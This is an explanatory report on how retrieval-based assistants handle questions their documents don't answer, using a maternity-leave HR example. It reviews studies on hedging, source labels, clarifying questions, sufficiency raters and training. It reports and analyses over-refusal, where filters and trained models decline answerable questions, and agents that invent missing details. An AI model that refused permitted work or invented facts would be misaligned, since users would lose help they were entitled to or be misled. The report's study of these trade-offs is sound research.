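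Evidence from a real workplace tool is more favourable to declining to answer. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes AVA, an assistant that answers only from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports. When the reports don't support an answer, AVA replies that it doesn't know, explains why and suggests how to rephrase the question. More than 2,200 people used it over five months, most of them working in development and public policy outside the World Bank, and the researchers interviewed 20.

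Most interviewees welcomed the refusals. One considered "I don't know" half of the answer, because it pointed to a gap in the research. Another said that if AVA kept declining, they were "just going to go and use Google". This is weak evidence that refusals drive people to other tools, since it is one person's stated intention and not observed behaviour. Others wanted AVA to ask for a missing detail, such as a year or a government agency, or to direct them to other sources. One found a bare "I don't know" rude. The researchers had no version of AVA that answered from memory, so the interviews can't show whether these users would have preferred one.

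### Hedges

The most informative experiment on hedging, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), measured trust, reliance and correct decisions together. In it, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. Everyone could also use any other source. In two of the AI groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

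| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | AI, first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Searched the internet themselves | 92.9% | 19.1% | 23.2% | 27.0% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy compared with unhedged answers. They brought accuracy almost back to the level of people who had no AI. Impersonal hedges changed both results in the same direction, but not significantly.

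People who saw no hedges agreed with about 67% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with about 52% for people who saw first-person hedges. Both groups agreed with about 95% or more of its right answers. These are rough estimates from the table, based on the fact that every question had two possible answers and the AI was right half the time. The averages used to calculate them come from separate statistical models, but the estimates fit the researchers' own finding that the gain came from less reliance on wrong answers.

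The hedges probably helped by prompting people to check the answers. They couldn't have helped by pointing to the errors, because the researchers assigned them at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Participants more often reported searching the internet when an answer had a first-person hedge, and some said they searched because the AI expressed doubt. A flag on an answer from memory should work better if it includes somewhere the reader can check.

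The case for "I'm not sure" over "it's not clear" is weaker than the headline result suggests. Among people who saw impersonal hedges, agreement was 84.7% for plain answers and 70.9% for hedged ones. Among those who saw first-person hedges, it fell only from 79.5% to 73.4%, which wasn't a significant drop. The only significant difference between the two groups was that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the AI again.

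Hedges can be more useful when they reflect how likely the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) examines the gap between a model's confidence and its readers' confidence. According to UC Irvine's summary (2025), 301 people judged how likely a model's answers were to be correct, on test questions ranging from high school to professional level. When they read the model's ordinary explanations, they consistently overestimated its accuracy.

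The researchers then varied the wording to match the model's internal confidence, using "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. A long, careful flag could therefore make readers more confident when it was meant to make them cautious. The experiments measured how people judged the answers, not what they would have done with them.

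The exact wording of a hedge matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
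| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These rates, from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), suggest that if an assistant with a 0.95 chance of being right about statutory leave opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", nearly everyone would ignore its answer. "Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" sound alike to most people, yet their rates are 32 points apart, so an operator should test the actual phrase it plans to use.

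Xu and colleagues (2025) had 156 people play *Codenames*, a word-guessing game, with help from a language model that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Medium uncertainty produced the most trust and satisfaction and the best performance, whether or not the model's help was accurate. But if an assistant sounded moderately sure of everything, its wording would no longer help readers decide which answers to check.

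General warnings have the same weakness. TRR 318, a German research programme, reports two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. Classifying images is very different from reading an HR answer, but given this result, operators have little reason to expect much from a permanent "AI can make mistakes" notice.

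### Removing doubtful content

An assistant can leave out a doubtful statement instead of hedging it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared the two approaches with 148 employees of one company. Participants read four AI-written biographies of little-known people, and after each one they judged whether a statement about the person was correct. Human annotators had checked every factual claim in the biographies and found 43% of the claims wrong.

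One group read the original text. The researchers highlighted the wrong parts for a second group and the right parts for a third. For the remaining groups, they replaced the wrong parts with "[..]" or made them vague, for example by changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s".

| | Original text | Wrong parts highlighted | Right parts highlighted | Wrong parts removed | Wrong parts made vague |
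|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Judged the statement correctly | 78% | 66% | 78% | 86% | 90% |
| Opened the reference link | 58% | 37% | 60% | 59% | 56% |

Removing the errors or making them vague led to significantly more trust than any of the other three versions. It also led to significantly more correct judgements than highlighting the errors, but not significantly more than leaving the text alone. Use of the link did not differ significantly between groups.

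Every participant in this experiment could check the biography against Wikipedia, and those who read the shortened text opened the link about as often as those who read the original. The results therefore don't fit very well with the idea that people simply trust what they can't check. The shortened text also deserved more trust, because the researchers had removed everything false.

But readers may have trusted the answer with its false statements removed only because it contained no visible mistakes or warnings. Testing this would require removing true statements instead and measuring whether trust rose just as much. This matters because a working assistant has no human annotators to mark its errors in advance, so it would cut some true statements and leave some false ones. The remaining false statements might then look vetted.

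The results support leaving a guess about full pay out of the HR assistant's answer, but they offer little reason to leave out "52 weeks". A vague answer such as "The company offers some paid leave" might be true and might well earn the employee's trust, but it would hide from her that the pages don't cover her question.

### Source labels

A small experiment in *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) comes closest to testing how people react to a flagged memory answer. Participants compared two answers to each question and said which they trusted more, first without labels and then with them. For 20 of the 30 questions, one answer came from relevant passages and the other only from the model's memory. For the other ten, the weaker answer covered just one aspect of the topic. The labels listed the supporting passages for the better answer and warned, for example, that the memory answer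 had "no traceable origin".

Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without labels and in 165 with them. This supports the concern that readers can't tell a memory answer from a sourced one unless told. In the 200 comparisons that involved a memory answer, the label shifted people's trust from the memory answer to the sourced one 50 times.

Those numbers come from only 21 people, six of whom supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Participants also saw the same pair twice with only the labels changed, so they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The experiment measured only trust. And when an assistant's sources fail, users don't have a sourced answer to choose instead.

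A label that gives only an answer's origin can also mislead. "No traceable origin" would accurately describe both "52 weeks" and an invented figure for full pay, and it would lower trust in both.

Lower trust doesn't always change what people do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers revise AI-written scholarly text using two interfaces. One gave ordinary citations, while the other, PaperTrail, broke the AI's answers into separate claims, matched each to evidence in the papers and marked unsupported ones. Participants trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they changed its text no more than with ordinary citations.

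The number of edits was an imperfect measure of reliance, because someone who checks a claim and finds it correct has no reason to change it. Still, participants were short of time and found that the extra detail cluttered the screen. An employee reading a reply between meetings is similarly rushed, so one short flag beside the figure that needs it is more likely to affect what she does than a breakdown of every sentence.

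### Questions back to the user

Some of AVA's users wanted it to ask a question instead of refusing to answer. Asking questions has a side effect, though. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. The AI first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person saw one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one of them.

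People who had answered the AI's questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. They accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group. For recommendations that contained an error, the rates were 52% and 39%. People accepted 60% of recommendations when the error concerned a topic the AI had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else.

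Part of the increase was reasonable, because the AI had used people's preferences and its recommendations suited them better. The evidence that questions made people worse at noticing errors is weaker than the evidence that questions made them accept more recommendations. Participants identified the error in 30% of faulty recommendations after questions and in 38% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

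The questions in this experiment were about preferences, not missing documents. But if the HR assistant asks the employee whether she works in the UK and then answers from memory, she may feel that it has understood her situation and check its reply less carefully, including any part unrelated to her answer. An answer from memory needs its flag just as much when it follows a question. Asking her to upload the maternity policy is different, because the upload gives the assistant a source that she can also read.

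### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared declining, giving a flagged answer from memory and asking the user a question after the same failed search. Nahar and colleagues note that real systems may give partial answers or ask for clarification, but they did not test these replies. Łajewska and Balog's study did not include declining as an option, and AVA's users never saw an answer from memory.

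Some inferences are still reasonable. If the HR assistant only declines, the employee will probably be dissatisfied, though a short reason will help as long as refusals are rare. She also won't plan her leave around a wrong figure from the assistant. If it answers from memory and says so, she will probably be happier than with a refusal and somewhat more careful than with an unflagged answer, but there may still be an even chance that she accepts a wrong figure. If it asks her a question, she will probably like that too, and then look less closely at what follows.

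The experiments on flags also used unusually bad advice. The AI was wrong half the time in the medical experiment and almost always in the film experiments. An assistant that answers from memory only when it has a good chance of being right will make far fewer mistakes, so a flag will prevent fewer wrong decisions and cause more unnecessary checks. It is therefore more important that a flag leaves right answers usable, which is a reason to avoid very doubtful wording for facts like the length of statutory leave.

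In a simple, direct test, researchers could give employees a question like the one about maternity leave, show each person one of the three replies at random, and record what they did next, how long it took and whether they ended up with the right facts. Including both a public fact and a private one would show whether trusting the "52 weeks" figure leads people to trust a guess about the firm's own terms.

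### What a flagged memory answer should contain

The experiments point to a short reply with these parts:

- what the supplied sources don't cover
- the answer from memory, with its origin in the same sentence
- how sure the assistant is, in words that match its chance of being right
- a specific place to check
- a plain "I don't know" for anything it can't answer, with a suggestion of where to find out

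Of these parts, matching the wording to the assistant's real confidence and keeping the reply short have the strongest evidence. The value of telling people where to check is an inference from the medical experiment, where hedges seemed to work by sending people to other sources. Nobody has tested whether the position of the flag matters. Putting it in the same sentence as the figure is a precaution, because people copy single sentences out of longer replies.

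For the HR question, the assistant could write:

> The handbook pages I received don't cover either part of your question. UK employees can take 52 weeks of statutory maternity leave. That comes from my general knowledge, but I'm confident of it, and you can check it on the GOV.UK page "Maternity pay and leave". I don't know how many weeks the company pays in full, but you could check your contract or ask HR.

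The reply makes no claim about the rest of the handbook, contractors or whether the firm offers enhanced pay. "I'm confident" suits a 0.95 chance of being right. If the chance were closer to 0.7 and the operator still wanted an answer, "I think it's 52 weeks, but please check before you rely on it" would be more accurate.

Where space is tight, the assistant can shorten the legal half of the answer to "52 weeks by law for UK employees (general knowledge, not the handbook; check GOV.UK)". If the employee pastes that line into an email to her manager, the email will also include the label.

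## How can an assistant tell whether to answer, search again or ask?

The choice depends on whether the supplied sources contain the answer and whether the model's memory is reliable on the question. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish between the two. The score for "52 weeks" may be high because the figure is on a handbook page or because it is in the model's memory, and only a figure from memory needs to be flagged as such.

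### Judging the sources

To judge whether the passages are sufficient, Joren and colleagues give them to a second model, the rater, along with the question but no proposed answer. They prompt the rater to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic. The rater then answers each one, explains its conclusion and outputs 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. For a question about full pay, the smaller questions might be whether the firm has its own scheme, how many weeks it covers and whether this employee qualifies.

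The researchers tested raters on 115 difficult cases that they had labelled by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched 93% of the labels when the prompt included a worked example and 87% when it didn't. With so few cases, the true rate with the example could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%. FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper model, matched 88%. It could read only a short text at a time, so the researchers split the passages into pieces and counted them as sufficient if any one piece was. This method misses answers that need two pieces, such as when one page says that ordinary leave is fully paid throughout and another gives its length. The published prompt for FLAMe has the definitions of its two labels the wrong way round, so an operator who copies it needs to swap them.

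The similarity scores that a search already calculates are a poor substitute for a rater, although using them would avoid an extra model call on every question. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) explain why in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*. A web cache reports a miss when it doesn't hold a page, but a similarity search always returns its closest passages, even if the answer is nowhere in the collection. In their example, answering when the director of *Parasite* was born takes two passages, one that names him and one that gives his birth year. If a passage about an award the film won in 2019 replaces the second one, the set is still on topic and contains a year, but it no longer answers the question.

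They also tried counting how many of the question's words appear in a passage. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this scored 0.993 at telling answerable questions from unrelated ones, but only 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were about the same passage. The handbook's "Maternity leave" page is an example of the harder case, because it is related to the question but doesn't answer it.

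More sophisticated scores have similar problems. In *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026), a system that answered only the 10% of questions whose top similarity scores were highest got 65.8% right, compared with 63.5% when it answered everything. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested two relevance scores on two datasets. Both did poorly on one dataset (0.69 and 0.63) and better on the other (0.76 and 0.83), where their ranking reversed. An operator that uses a cut-off therefore has to set it using questions about its own documents.

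Some tests overstate how well similarity scores detect insufficient context, because they count passages as insufficient whenever the search missed the document that the dataset marks as correct. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, found that 28% to 72% of the sets labeled insufficient this way contained the answer anyway, and the share was higher for better search engines. With the faulty labels, the best detector of insufficient context appeared to be a search score computed without reading the documents.

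Chen and colleagues built a cheap local alternative called RINSE. It checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages as sufficient when it reads them together. They measured how often each method scored a sufficient set above an insufficient one:

| Method | Average over six datasets |
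|---|---|
| RINSE | 0.837 |
| Joren's prompt on GPT-6 Luna | 0.784 |
| Best earlier local method | 0.746 |
| Joren's prompt on a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 0.540 |

The comparison slightly disadvantages GPT-6 Luna because it could answer only yes or no. It often gave both sets the same label, which counted as half a success. It also beat RINSE on the dataset in which people wrote the unanswerable questions to fit the passage. The last row shows that Joren's prompt needs a capable model.

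A good ranking doesn't guarantee a useful filter. Chen and colleagues used RINSE to filter questions before they reached twelve open models, which were told to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. With the filter, the share of questions answered despite insufficient documents fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share answered with sufficient documents also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. If 95 of every 100 questions had sufficient documents, the filter would block about twelve answerable questions for each unsupported answer it prevented. A filter like this suits an assistant whose search often fails.

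The 63.6% is far above the roughly 1% that Setiawan measured with a similar instruction. Setiawan's reply format may explain part of the gap, but Chen's cases were also harder, because many still included some of the necessary passages.

### Judging memory

The usual way to estimate whether a model knows something is to have it rate its own answer. One such measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct. Joren and colleagues had a model answer each question 20 times, then asked it five times whether the answer was correct, without showing it the answer key, and turned the verdicts into a probability. *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) describes a variant in which the model sees its most likely answer alongside the other sampled answers and is asked whether that answer is true or false. P(True) is then the probability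 that the model's next word is "True".

Making so many calls to commercial models would be expensive, so Joren and colleagues asked each model for its two most likely answers, with a probability for each, and kept the higher probability.

With no handbook pages in the prompt, a model might answer "52 weeks" in 19 of 20 samples and rate it correct every time. Its answers for weeks at full pay might range from six to 26, which would reveal that it was guessing. But agreement is weaker evidence when all the samples use the same passages. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) points out that repeated sampling can't expose an error if the search returns the same wrong material each time. For example, 20 samples based on the old handbook could all give eight weeks.

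Irrelevant passages also distort a model's confidence. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven uncertainty measures on two older 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Llama 2. One measure compares ten sampled answers and gives a higher score the more they differ. On a set of questions about little-known subjects, adding an irrelevant document lowered Mistral's score from 0.48 to 0.05, almost as far as a relevant document did (0.03). Llama 2's score fell from 0.52 to 0.32. But where Llama 2's answer stayed the same, its score rose from 0.26 to 0.31, so its false certainty must have come from questions where the irrelevant document changed the answer.

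Soudani and colleagues propose correcting an uncertainty score U as follows:

U′ = (1.2 − 0.05e − 0.05b − 0.9a) · U

Here e is how closely the answers with and without documents agree, b is how well the documents support the answer given without them, and a is how well they support the answer given with them. All three run from 0 to 1. When the answers agree, the correction multiplies the uncertainty by 0.2 if the documents fully support them and by 1.15 if the documents don't support them at all. This made the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But it would make "52 weeks" look much less certain than a figure from the handbook, only because the pages cover something else. The resulting score suits an assistant that should answer only from documents, but it's a poor estimate of what the model remembers.

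Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, found similar problems when they asked four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to state their confidence. With ordinary search results, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy exceeded 40 percentage points. Adding two irrelevant passages to a correct one made the models more confident and their confidence less informative. On deliberately noisy passages, P(True) scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. Asking for a confidence figure scored about 0.61 to 0.73.

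Confidence doesn't always rise, however. In *URAG* (2026), ten irrelevant documents lowered accuracy and certainty on two of three datasets and had little effect on the one where the model already did well. Larger models may also be steadier than those in the other two studies. Still, these results are a good reason to test the model's memory with the documents removed. Liu and colleagues propose a similar rule that if no passage helps, the model's answer and confidence should match what it would give with no passages.

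That test doesn't measure any help a model gets from an incomplete page, so an operator should also collect past questions with their usual search results and record how often answers with each confidence score were right. The scores need some such adjustment anyway, because a model's "95% sure" can't be taken as a 0.95 chance of being right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier evaluations found systematic overconfidence and large effects from the wording of the prompt.

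### Combining the two judgements

The simplest policy is to decline whenever the rater finds the context insufficient. On one dataset, Joren and colleagues found that 55.4% of questions had insufficient context, and GPT-4o answered 61.4% of those questions correctly. Declining them all would have lost about 34 correct answers per 100 questions, nearly half of the model's correct answers.

It would also have prevented up to 21 wrong answers. With k = 4, declining all of these questions is better than answering them all if nine or more of the answers would be wrong. The loss is smaller when questions depend more on the documents. On the 115 hand-labelled cases, five models correctly answered 8% to 23% of the questions with insufficient context. An HR assistant that is mostly asked about the firm's own terms would score closer to these figures.

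Joren and colleagues do better than either blanket policy with selective generation, which decides question by question:

1. The model answers and rates its own answer, which gives a number r between 0 and 1.
2. The rater labels the context, with s = 1 for sufficient and s = 0 for insufficient.
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model fitted to past questions, turns r and s into a chance of error.
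4. The system declines if that chance is too high.

In terms of the chance p that the answer is right, the regression has the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁r + w₂s))

The weights w come from the past questions. Suppose they turn out to be −2, 4 and 1.5:

| Question | r | s | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal length of leave, from memory | 0.95 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Weeks at full pay, a guess | 0.30 | 0 | 0.31 |
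| Whom to notify, stated on a page | 0.60 | 1 | 0.87 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the system answers the first and third questions. At 0.9, it declines all three. Lowering the threshold increases coverage, the share of questions the system answers, but usually lowers accuracy on those it answers.

The researchers compared this method with self-rated confidence alone when both answered the same share of questions. Accuracy improved by over 10% for Gemma 27B on one dataset when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right, and by over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of them. On a dataset where Gemma got only 18.4% right, the sufficiency label didn't help, because the regression gave it no weight.

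Selective generation estimates whether an answer is right, but not whether the assistant may give it or where it came from. In the table, the answer about the legal length of leave passes the threshold even though the pages don't cover it. If the assistant has been told to use only the documents, it should still decline. If it hasn't, the system should keep the label s after the regression has used it, because s = 0 indicates that the answer needs a flag.

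*I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) describes CERTA, a system whose dashboard lets users choose what happens when certainty is low. The system can answer as usual, say only "I don't know" or fall back on the model's own knowledge. A study assistant could offer the same setting, but an HR assistant could do so only as far as the firm allows answers from memory.

The setting is more promising than the score it relies on. CERTA measures the similarity between each pair among the question, the context and the answer. Its fullest version averages the three scores and gives the model the result in a second prompt. These averages tend to stay close to 0.5, so a user can learn little from them. An appropriately uncertain reply about the meaning of life scored 0.59, while a confident answer based on an irrelevant passage scored 0.47.

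CERTA made models more cautious. With incomplete context, GPT-4.1 answered 19 of 30 questions confidently under an ordinary prompt but only six under one version of CERTA. Most of the questions were about preferences or morals, so this is weak evidence about factual gaps. CERTA's stricter prompts also discouraged answers that were openly drawn from memory. In one factual example, the ordinary system was asked which holiday the goddess Eostre is related to. It replied that the context didn't cover this but that, from general knowledge, the answer was Easter. The reply broke the instruction to use only the context, but it was honest about where the answer came from. Di Scala and colleagues haven't yet tested the dashboard or its three fallbacks with users.

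### Searching again

Before falling back on memory or declining, an assistant should consider why the sources failed, because the remedy depends on the cause.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | Different readings have different answers | Cover each reading, or ask which one the user means |
| Missing or unreadable file | The question refers to something the assistant can't read | Ask for it again |
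| Poor search query | The assistant can name the missing fact and a new way to look for it | Search again |
| Fact absent from the collection | Well-aimed searches return only neighbouring topics | Stop searching, then use memory if it is reliable or decline |

A better search can help a great deal when the fact exists. In *CMASS* (2026), a model missed 34 questions when it did its own searching, but answered 32 of them correctly when the researchers gave it the right documents. Its own searches may have already found some of those documents, so poor searching may not explain all 32 errors.

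More searching can do harm when a question has no definite answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which were unanswerable because they concerned unknown facts, rested on false premises or left out something essential. Search raised the models' average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. They did worst on questions with missing details, correctly declining only 22.0% with search. In a separate test of o4-mini, accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while the model kept getting worse at declining unanswerable questions.

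This appears to conflict with *DeclineCraft*, where a single search made models decline more unanswerable questions. The retrieved text may explain the difference. A list on a game wiki can show that an item is missing, but few web pages state that a question has no answer. Xie and colleagues found that models correctly declined 89% to 99% of unanswerable questions when all the retrieved evidence indicated that there was no answer, but only 16% to 20% when all of it seemed to support an answer.

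They also measured the cost per correct reply, counting the text each model read and wrote plus a charge for every search. On average, search doubled this cost. After a run of answerable questions, GPT-4o-mini declined fewer unanswerable ones, so an employee who has received several good answers from the HR assistant may be more likely to get a guess about full pay.

Telling models that they may decline to answer raised the rate of correct refusals from 50.2% to 60.2% across six models and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Adding examples of proper refusals raised the correct refusal rate to 63.4%. Adding documents that marked questions as unanswerable helped less (53.8%), perhaps because the search ranked them too low. An HR team could still write such a document, for example one stating that full-pay terms are in each employee's contract, and check that a search for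 maternity pay finds it.

An assistant also needs a rule for when to stop searching. A prompt in *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (2026) permits another search only if the model can name a concrete missing fact or write a query aimed directly at it. Asking for "more context" isn't enough. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) uses a more formal test, which extracts the facts stated in the passages and applies if-then rules to them until nothing new follows. If the answer is among the results, the context is sufficient. Otherwise, the next search targets the unmet requirement.

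If the assistant still doesn't know how many weeks of full maternity pay are offered, "enhanced maternity pay weeks" is a reasonable second query. If that returns only the terms for enhanced sick pay, the assistant should stop, because a third search for "more HR information" has no clear target.

### Asking the user

Models rarely ask for clarification, even when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), Claude models asked more often than the other models, but on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding retrieved passages lowered the rate further, probably because a passage about one reading of a question makes that reading look like the only one.

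Stronger search agents still don't reliably ask when they should. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much less accurate on harder ambiguities, as models followed plausible but wrong lines of search without asking. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier tests in which ten models asked too rarely and got worse at asking as a conversation went on. In another earlier test it describes, agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

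Each question takes the user's time, so asking more isn't always better. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) proposes asking only if the reply would change the result, and deducts 0.1 for each question in its simulated conversations. The scoring rule for memory answers can include the same deduction. Suppose an employee asks "How much leave can I take?" and there is a 0.7 chance that she means maternity leave. With k = 4, answering on that assumption scores at best 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5. If asking raises the chance of a right answer to 0.95, asking first scores 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.65.

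By contrast, asking how long she has worked for the firm can't change the legal length of leave, so it would lower the score from 0.75 to 0.65 without improving the answer. The question might be worth asking to work out full pay, but only if the assistant has the firm's terms and they depend on length of service.

The 0.1 penalty for asking a question may be too low. The simulated user always replies, but an employee may give up. People who have answered an AI's questions also tend to accept its recommendations more readily. Sometimes the assistant can answer both readings of a question. If someone asks for the capital of Georgia, "Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the US state" takes less time than a clarifying question. Asking is better when there are many possible readings or each needs a long answer.

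### The decision, step by step

These checks fit into a short procedure:

1. Split the question into parts, and note whether the operator allows answers from memory.
2. If a part is ambiguous and the reading matters, cover each reading or ask. If a file is missing, ask for it.
3. Rate the sources for each part. If they are sufficient, answer from them.
4. If they aren't, and the assistant can name the missing fact and a new query for it, search again and repeat the rating.
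5. If the fact is still missing, the operator allows memory answers and the fact is public, test the model's memory without the documents. If the chance of being right meets the threshold, give a flagged memory answer.
6. Otherwise decline that part, and suggest where the user could find out.

The employee's question has two parts. She has made clear that she is an employee in the UK, so the assistant doesn't need to ask her anything. The rater marks the handbook pages as insufficient for both parts. The assistant searches for "enhanced maternity pay weeks", gets the sick-pay terms and stops searching.

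When asked for the legal length of leave without any documents, the model repeatedly answers 52 weeks. If past results put the chance of being right at 0.95, above the threshold of 0.8, the assistant gives the figure with a flag. The firm's terms are private, so the assistant doesn't test its memory for the part about full pay and declines to answer it. Even a high confidence score there would more likely reflect what is typical of employers than knowledge of this one.

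The most damaging mistake in this procedure is a wrong "sufficient" at step 3. If the rater accepts the sick-pay terms as an answer about maternity pay, the assistant will present them as the firm's policy, with no flag and no further checks. Requiring an exact quotation for each figure is a simple safeguard, if something also checks that the quotation is about maternity pay. A wrong "insufficient" usually does less harm, because it leads to an extra search, an unnecessary flag or a refusal that sends the employee to HR.

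## How can training teach the right choice?

A developer could try to teach an assistant to handle failed searches better by training it on many examples, each paired with the right reply. But the right reply depends on what the pages contain, what the model remembers and what the operator allows. If the HR assistant's pages don't cover the legal length of maternity leave, "I don't know" is right only if the operator forbids answers from memory or the model is too small to recall the figure reliably.

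Even closely related models need different labels. When Sun and colleagues sorted questions from TriviaQA into the four cases, they found 3,588 whose answers were in neither the passages nor Llama-2-7B's memory, compared with 2,652 for the larger Llama-2-13B. Labels made for the smaller model would teach the larger one to decline hundreds of questions it could answer, while labels made for the larger model would teach the smaller one to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

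### Sorting questions before labelling them

Sun and colleagues' method, Divide-Then-Align, considers the passages and the model's memory, but not the operator's instruction. They began with models that other researchers had fine-tuned on a mixture of useful and useless passages, always with the right answer as the target. This training makes a model harder to distract, but it also teaches it to answer every question. Two of the three starting models never declined a test question.

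When sorting the questions, they counted one as known only if the model got it right in all ten attempts without passages. GPT-4o, which judged the passages, matched the majority of three human annotators on 93 of 100 samples. For each case, the researchers built pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected:

| What can supply the answer | Preferred reply | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and passages | The right answer | "I don't know" |
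| Memory only | The right answer | Wrong answers given with the useless passages; "I don't know" |
| Passages only | The right answer | Wrong answers given with or without the passages; "I don't know" |
| Neither | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with or without the passages; the right answer |

In the last row, even the right answer counts as a rejected reply, because rewarding a lucky guess could encourage speculation. The memory-only row matters more for the HR assistant. The preferred reply in that row gives the answer without saying where it came from, so a model trained this way would tell the employee "52 weeks" without mentioning that the figure came from memory. The training also includes no instructions to answer only from the documents, so it can't teach a model to follow them.

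The main training technique is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model so that preferred replies become more probable relative to rejected ones. For each pair, the loss to be minimised is

L_DPO = −log σ(τ(s₁ − s₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the log-probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected replies, τ is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With τ = 1, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the preferred reply is 2 ahead.

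DPO alone tended to make the rejected replies less likely without making the preferred ones much better. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second term that trains the model directly on the preferred reply, and a third that trains it to predict which of the four cases a question belongs to. The third term made little difference, but without the second, the model declined only 3.5% of the questions that neither store could answer.

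They tested the method on 3,000 questions. For Llama-2-7B, their percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Per 100 questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 46 | 42 |
| Wrong answers | 54 | 22 |
| Declined, and neither store had the answer | 0 | 22 |
| Declined, although memory or passages had the answer | 0 | 14 |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, while right answers fell by only about four. Most of the 14 unnecessary refusals therefore replaced answers that would have been wrong. Sun and colleagues count both right answers and justified refusals toward overall accuracy, which reached 64.1% after training, compared with 51.4% for the best confidence check added to the same model without retraining.

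The trained model still makes too many mistakes for uses that require care. With k = 4, it scores 42 − 4 × 22 = −46, and it scores higher than declining every question only if k is below about 1.9. A stronger model should start with a better score.

Sorting questions by both whether the passages contain the answer and whether the model's memory does seems to matter. When Sun and colleagues instead made "I don't know" the preferred reply whenever the passages lacked the answer, overall accuracy was 58.9%. When they made it the preferred reply whenever the model's memory lacked the answer, accuracy was 45.8%, and the model often failed to use good passages. But they treated answers from memory as acceptable when scoring. An operator who wants answers only from the documents would count many of the first model's "unnecessary" refusals as correct.

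The training carried over only partly to other kinds of question. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, a model trained on the original datasets declined 76.7% of the questions that neither its memory nor the supplied sources could answer. But it correctly answered only 30.4% of the others, down from 44.3% before training. Training on HotpotQA itself raised the share answered correctly to 52.0%.

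Sun and colleagues also trained a model to treat passages with altered facts as useless. Its overall accuracy on similar altered and unaltered passages rose from 43.5% to 81.2%. This looks much better than the protection Setiawan got from instructions, but the training and test passages came from the same dataset, so the model may have learned to recognise that dataset's alterations. An old handbook page wouldn't contain any alterations and would look exactly like a current page, except perhaps for its date.

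### What other methods reward

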